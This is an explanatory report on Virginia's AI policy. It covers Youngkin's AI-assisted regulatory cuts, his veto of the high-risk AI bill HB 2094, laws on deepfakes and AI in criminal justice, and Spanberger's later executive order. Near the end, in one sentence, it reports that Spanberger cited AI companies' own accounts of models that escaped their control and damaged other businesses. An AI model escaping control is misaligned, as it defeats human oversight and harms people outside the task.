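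Partial credit made a large difference in housing. The Department of Housing and Community Development had 161,262 requirements, almost half the state's total, and judged 98.5% of them critical to health, safety and welfare. Because ORM's rules protected critical requirements from elimination, the department instead estimated that Virginia's changes to the national model building code saved $24,102 on a typical new house. It divided that by $93,870, an estimate of what all regulation adds to the cost of a house, and claimed a reduction of 25.7%. ORM's final table shows 48,237 fewer requirements for the department, 40% of the statewide reduction, although few of them can actually have been eliminated.

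The department calculated the $24,102 by comparing Virginia's code with the national model, not with Virginia's previous code, so the figure does not show how much cheaper houses became under Youngkin. The governor's office first estimated total yearly savings of $1.2 billion and attributed $700 million of that to these housing changes.

Agencies also removed more than 57,000 requirements from outside documents that their regulations had incorporated by reference. They had stopped enforcing many of these documents and had never meant the public to follow every provision of others. Removing the requirements makes the law easier to follow but probably saves little money. Cary Coglianese, who directs the Penn Program on Regulation, similarly told VPM News that headline totals can include many pages that "nobody reads anymore".

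ORM's final total for the savings was $1.4 billion a year, or $420 per household. The total is based on each agency's forecast of the savings from its own changes, though some of the forecasts are plausible and modest, such as $2.7 million a year from shorter cosmetology training. Philip Agee, who teaches construction at Virginia Tech, told VPM News that the state needed to study how buildings turn out under the new rules, since governments tend to make changes and never review the results.

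### What AI contributed

AI had little to do with most of the reduction in regulatory requirements. Agencies had streamlined 26.8% of requirements when Youngkin signed Order 51, and his spokesman said AI had played no role in the first 25%, according to Royal Examiner's *Youngkin Turns to AI to Cut More Red Tape Across Virginia Government*. The total passed 35% by December, according to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *ORM Regulatory Modernization Highlights* (2025). If the spokesman was right, AI could have contributed to at most 10.7 of the final 35.7 percentage points, or 30% of the reduction.

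The real share is probably much smaller. *The Virginia Model* (Bull and McLaughlin 2025) said in July 2025 that the state was already on pace to reach 33%. If that projection left out the AI pilot, AI can account for less than three percentage points. ORM called the pilot "highly successful" in its final report but did not estimate how many requirements agencies cut because of it.

The evidence on guidance documents is clearer. The tool scanned every guidance document on the state's regulatory website and typically suggested cuts of 10% to 50%. But agencies had already cut 47.9% of the words in their guidance before the order, and the final figure was only 49.69%. ORM wrote that almost all of the reduction came from deleting whole documents. Many agencies wanted to act on the AI's suggestions but told ORM they lacked time. ORM thought the remaining text could be cut by a further 20%, which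 would be a real contribution if a later administration did it.

When it announced the order, the Office of the Governor of Virginia also predicted that AI would help the "handful" of agencies still short of the 25% reduction goal to meet it. Six months later, 20 of 66 agencies were still short, including the Department of Health, which had cut 0.8%.

Agency staff were responsible for checking the tool's output. Bull called the tool "another set of eyes", and Youngkin's spokesman told Fox News that AI only made recommendations. ORM does not appear to have published how often agencies found those recommendations wrong. Coglianese wanted governments to test several models and monitor their performance more rigorously as the stakes rose. Bull expected AI to let the state manage with much smaller teams, which would leave fewer people to catch mistakes.

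Jones gave two different accounts of the product. He told Reason that it was neutral and simply found the law behind each regulation. He told VPM News that he had started the company because AI could "supplant the unelected administrative state". The tool may well report statutes accurately, but Virginia used it to look for rules to cut, not for places where the law called for stronger ones.

### After Youngkin

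The program did not continue in the form Youngkin gave it. Vulcan's pilot contract covered only 2025, and ORM, which had overseen the pilot, closed when his administration ended. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) confirmed that Spanberger would not continue the office. The statement concerned a 2026 bill to establish ORM by law, for about $484,000 a year.

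Spanberger issued her own order on regulations on June 30, 2026, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Executive Actions*. Agencies must still review their regulations periodically, and the office's *Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* requires them to consider whether each one is necessary, clear and cost-effective. It is uncertain whether they must still use AI in these reviews.

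## The veto of HB 2094 and decisions on other AI bills

HB 2094 would have set rules for companies that build or use AI systems for important decisions about people. Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat, introduced it in January 2025 and modeled it on a 2024 Colorado law. The House of Delegates passed it 51 to 47 on February 4. The Senate passed an amended version 21 to 19, and the House accepted the changes 52 to 46 on February 20, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025). Democrats held 51 House seats, so at least one Republican must have voted for the final version. The bill would have taken effect on July 1, 2026, more than five months after Youngkin left office.

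### What HB 2094 required

The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) covered AI systems designed to make consequential decisions on their own or to be a "substantial factor" in them. These were decisions with a major effect on whether someone gets a job, a place in school, a loan, housing, health care, insurance or legal help, or on their marital status or release from prison. The act defined "algorithmic discrimination" as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. The employment law firm Ogletree noted that a company could be liable for biased results it never intended.

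HB 2094 would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The bill listed steps for each, and a court would have presumed that a company that followed them had taken reasonable care.

Suppose a chain of stores in Richmond buys a hiring tool that scores applicants' résumés and their answers to an online questionnaire, and automatically rejects anyone who scores below 60. Under HB 2094, the vendor would count as the developer and would have to give the chain documents explaining the tool's purpose, its known limitations, how the vendor tested it for bias and how to monitor it. If the vendor later changed the tool in a way that created a new risk of discrimination, it would have 90 days to update the documents.

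The chain is the deployer, so before it uses the tool, it has to adopt a risk management policy and complete an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, its input data and the risk of discrimination. By the time applicants start the questionnaire, the chain must tell them that they are dealing with AI, which traits the tool measures and why those traits matter for the job.

If the tool used information that applicants had not supplied themselves, such as records from a data broker, the chain would have to give those it rejected reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal. It would not have to do any of this if the tool used only their résumés and answers.

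Two definitions could also have exempted the chain from the bill entirely. An AI score was a "substantial factor" only if the company used it as the "principal basis" for a decision, meaning without human review or meaningful human consideration. If a recruiter properly considered each score before deciding, the tool would probably not be high-risk. The bill also protected only "consumers", a term that excluded anyone acting in an "employment context". Legislators presumably meant to exclude existing employees, not job applicants, since the bill listed access to employment among the decisions it covered. The bill also required courts to read its protections broadly, but an employer could still have argued that applicants were excluded.

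The bill exempted nineteen kinds of technology, including spreadsheets, cybersecurity software, and chatbots that give information or recommendations and are subject to a policy against discriminatory content. It also exempted insurers that state regulators already supervised for unfair discrimination, along with many uses of AI in health care. It treated banks as compliant if their regulators had published rules or guidance on high-risk AI.

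Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, so individuals could not sue under it. The penalty was up to $1,000 per violation, or between $1,000 and $10,000 if the violation was willful, plus legal costs. If a court counted each applicant as a separate violation, the store chain could owe up to $200,000 for failing to notify 200 applicants, or up to $2 million if it had acted willfully. The attorney general could first give a company 45 days to fix the problem. A company that found a violation itself and fixed it within 45 days had a defense if it otherwise complied with the bill.

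### The veto message

Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 on March 24, 2025. It was one of 157 bills he vetoed that session, and he proposed amendments to another 160, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services. In his veto message, he called the bill a "burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework".

He argued that many existing laws already dealt with discrimination, privacy, data use and libel. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had made the same argument in a letter asking for the veto, and added that legislators had not studied which of the harms Virginia law already covered. That is a fair criticism of the bill's ban on discrimination, because the bill dealt with treatment that was already "unlawful". It is a much weaker criticism of the notices and impact assessments, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to sue under any law. In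 the Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025), Maldonado said the bill would have ensured that nobody could use AI to discriminate in areas such as housing and health care. That overstated the bill, which required only reasonable care, and only from the companies it covered.

Youngkin also called the bill's framework too rigid for such a fast-moving industry. The bill was fairly flexible on technical standards, which could change without a new law. It referred companies to the latest version of a risk management framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, or to an international equivalent, and presumed that systems conforming to either one met the related requirements. But changing the list of exempt technologies would have required new legislation, and the exemption for chatbots might have become outdated as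 companies gave chatbots more tasks.

Youngkin's best argument was that the bill would be especially hard on startups without "large legal compliance departments". It had no exemption based on company size, while Virginia's consumer data privacy law, as the Chamber pointed out, does give small businesses relief. Under HB 2094, a company's size mattered only when the attorney general decided whether to give it time to fix a violation, a provision the Transparency Coalition listed among the bill's features. The Chamber also reported that 98% of small businesses use tools that are in some way AI-enabled. Few of those tools make consequential decisions, however. A small employer using a hiring tool could have based its impact assessment on the vendor's documents, or avoided the bill by having a person make the decision. A startup selling the tool would have had neither option, because it would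 have had to write the documents itself. Youngkin could have sent the bill back with an exemption for small firms, but he vetoed it instead.

Youngkin also predicted that the bill would reduce jobs, investment and access to new technology in Virginia. He cited the thousands of tech jobs and 10,000 startups that he said his administration had helped create, but he did not estimate how large the losses would be. The direct effect on data centers would have been small, since the bill exempted data storage, networking and web hosting. The bill also gave AI companies little reason to leave, because a Maryland startup selling a hiring tool to Virginia employers would have had the same duties as a Virginia one, while a Virginia startup with customers only in other states would have had none. His prediction about access to technology is more plausible, because some vendors might have stopped selling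 certain tools in Virginia. Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, argued, also without giving figures, that people need transparency and accountability from AI companies before they can trust AI and get its full benefits.

Finally, Youngkin cited Executive Order 30 as evidence that he supported responsible governance of AI. The order was no substitute for HB 2094, because it applied to state agencies and their suppliers, while the bill covered private business and excluded governments from its definition of a "person". A separate bill on public bodies' use of high-risk AI, HB 2046, died in the legislature, according to the bill tracker VPAP.

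### Opposition from both sides

On February 20, the R Street Institute (2025), a think tank that favors limited government, asked Youngkin to veto HB 2094. It called the bill heavy-handed and compared it to the European Union's approach, which it blamed for driving away investment. It also warned of frivolous lawsuits, a weak objection because only the attorney general could enforce the bill.

The letter quoted Vice President JD Vance's warning that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In his message, Youngkin similarly wrote that the bill risked "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off". He may have borrowed the phrase, but it is so common that the similarity is weak evidence. Levi and Ridgway (2025), in *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions About the Future of State-Level Regulation*, suggested that the veto might signal that state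 Republicans were adopting the Trump administration's opposition to AI regulation, particularly rules about bias.

The privacy group EPIC also wanted the bill to fail, but because it thought the bill was too weak. In EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), law fellow Kara Williams said the bill had too many loopholes to protect Virginians and that the group was pleased by the veto. EPIC still thought these systems urgently needed regulation and hoped to work on a stronger bill the next year.

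The bill's text supports much of EPIC's complaint. In *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025), the law firm Faegre Drinker described the bill as more industry-friendly than Colorado's law and singled out the "principal basis" test. Unlike Colorado, Virginia would not have required companies to report to the attorney general. Business groups could still be right about the cost, because a vendor would have had to document its hiring tool even though many of its customers could avoid the bill's requirements by adding a human reviewer.

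The House upheld the veto on April 2.

### Deepfakes and criminal justice

On the day of the veto, Youngkin signed another of Maldonado's bills, HB 2124, on deepfakes. It applied to AI-generated audio, images, text or video that realistically but falsely depicted a person. Virginia's laws on defamation and insulting words would cover this material, and using it to commit fraud would be a separate misdemeanor. The person depicted could also sue the fraudster.

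The only part of HB 2124 that took effect in 2025 was an order for the attorney general to convene a work group, although the Transparency Coalition reported that the rest would become binding law that year too. The Virginia General Assembly's *Virginia House Bill HB2124* (2025) contains a reenactment clause, so the new offense and the changes to defamation law needed another vote in the 2026 session. It is unclear whether they got one. The legislature added the clause itself, since Youngkin signed the bill without amending it.

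The group found that prosecutors could already punish fraud without proving that the criminal had used AI, according to the Virginia Office of the Attorney General's *Synthetic Digital Content Workgroup Report per Chapter 407 Enactment Clause 2* (2026). It also found that proving the use of AI for the new offense would almost certainly take an expert witness, and that an extra misdemeanor would add little to the sentence for a felony. The group suggested making the offense more serious or treating the use of deepfakes as grounds for a longer sentence.

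HB 1642 covered AI tools used in criminal justice, such as software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. As passed, it barred officials from basing decisions on bail, prosecution, sentencing or parole "solely" on an AI tool's recommendation or prediction. Youngkin replaced that sentence with a rule that no such decision could be made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The House accepted his amendments 96 to 0 and the Senate 40 to 0, and the law took effect on July 1, 2025, according to Plural Policy (2025).

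Youngkin's wording is clearer about who must be involved but arguably requires less of them. A judge who simply adopted a risk score would have broken the law under the original wording, but may well comply with the version now in the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), because the judge is a human decision-maker.

Youngkin also narrowed a sentence on legal challenges in the Virginia General Assembly's *Virginia House Bill HB1642* (2025). The original version allowed challenges to the use of "any such tool, recommendation, or prediction". He removed only the word "tool". Defendants can still object to the software's recommendations and predictions, but they may find it harder to argue that a court should not use the software at all.

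The National Court Reporters Association had lobbied the governor's office on HB 1642 and one other AI bill, according to The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025).

### The one-hour limit on social media

Youngkin was willing to regulate technology companies to protect children. In 2025 he signed SB 854, which requires social media platforms to make reasonable efforts to identify users under 16 and to limit them to one hour a day on each service. Parents can raise or lower the limit. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

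NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, YouTube and Reddit, sued. In late February 2026, Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles ruled that the law probably violates the First Amendment and barred the state from enforcing it against NetChoice's members, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Virginia Time Limits For Social Media*. She objected that Virginia was keeping minors from protected speech until their parents overrode the state's limit. Youngkin's party had lost office by then, but the new attorney general, Jay Jones, pledged to appeal, Nuechterlein (2026) reported.

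On August 24, a divided federal appeals court refused to let Virginia enforce the law during the appeal. At a hearing, one judge said the law had a "big brother atmosphere" and suggested he would uphold the injunction, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*.

### Youngkin on AI risk and federal limits

Youngkin has said little in public about which dangers of AI worry him. When he announced his AI task force in October 2024, he spoke of "amazing opportunities" and "inherent risks that we must tackle head-on", according to MeriTalk's *Virginia Launches AI Task Force*. He did not name the risks in that statement, but he was more specific when he banned DeepSeek from state devices, mainly out of concern for data security.

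In December 2025, a month before Youngkin left office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy. The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), also required the department to select laws to refer to a task force created to challenge them in court. Youngkin does not appear to have taken a public position on federal limits to state AI laws, either as governor or since. In his veto message, he argued that HB 2094 would be bad for Virginia but did not address whether states should leave AI regulation to Congress.

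### After the veto

In August 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the start date of the state's AI law from February 1 to June 30, 2026, after months of argument over changes to it. The delay gives some support to Youngkin's view that broad AI laws are hard to write, but it doesn't show that Virginia's narrower bill would have had the same problems.

SB 141, an AI bill in Virginia's 2026 session, would have required a conspicuous label on campaign advertisements that contain synthetic media. Negotiators from the two houses were still working on it on March 12, two days before the session ended, according to VPAP's *SB141* (2026).

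Spanberger issued Executive Order 22 on September 18, 2026. It covers data centers and AI risk, and its tone is very different from Youngkin's. For data centers, she set goals on public consultation, the environment, household energy costs, clean power and jobs, and gave the state's chief energy officer 120 days to publish a guide for local governments. The guide will include questions for developers about power, water and noise, and model agreements on community benefits. She did not impose a moratorium on construction (Beyer, 2026, *Spanberger issues executive order to hold data centers ‘accountable’*).

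The order created a "rapid-response" task force on AI and a policy planning unit to support it. Spanberger's reasons went well beyond the discrimination that HB 2094 addressed. According to the Office of the Governor of Virginia, they included job losses, the use of people's health data and children's images without permission, and foreign actors seeking help with biological weapons. She also cited AI companies' own reports of models that had escaped their control and damaged other businesses. She wrote that states had to do more because the federal government had failed to act.

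But Spanberger did not think states could handle every risk themselves. The following week she wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson and other congressional leaders asking for a national framework. She called Congress's inaction "absolute negligence at the federal level", according to *Virginia Governor Spanberger Urges Congress to Set National AI Guardrails* (2026).
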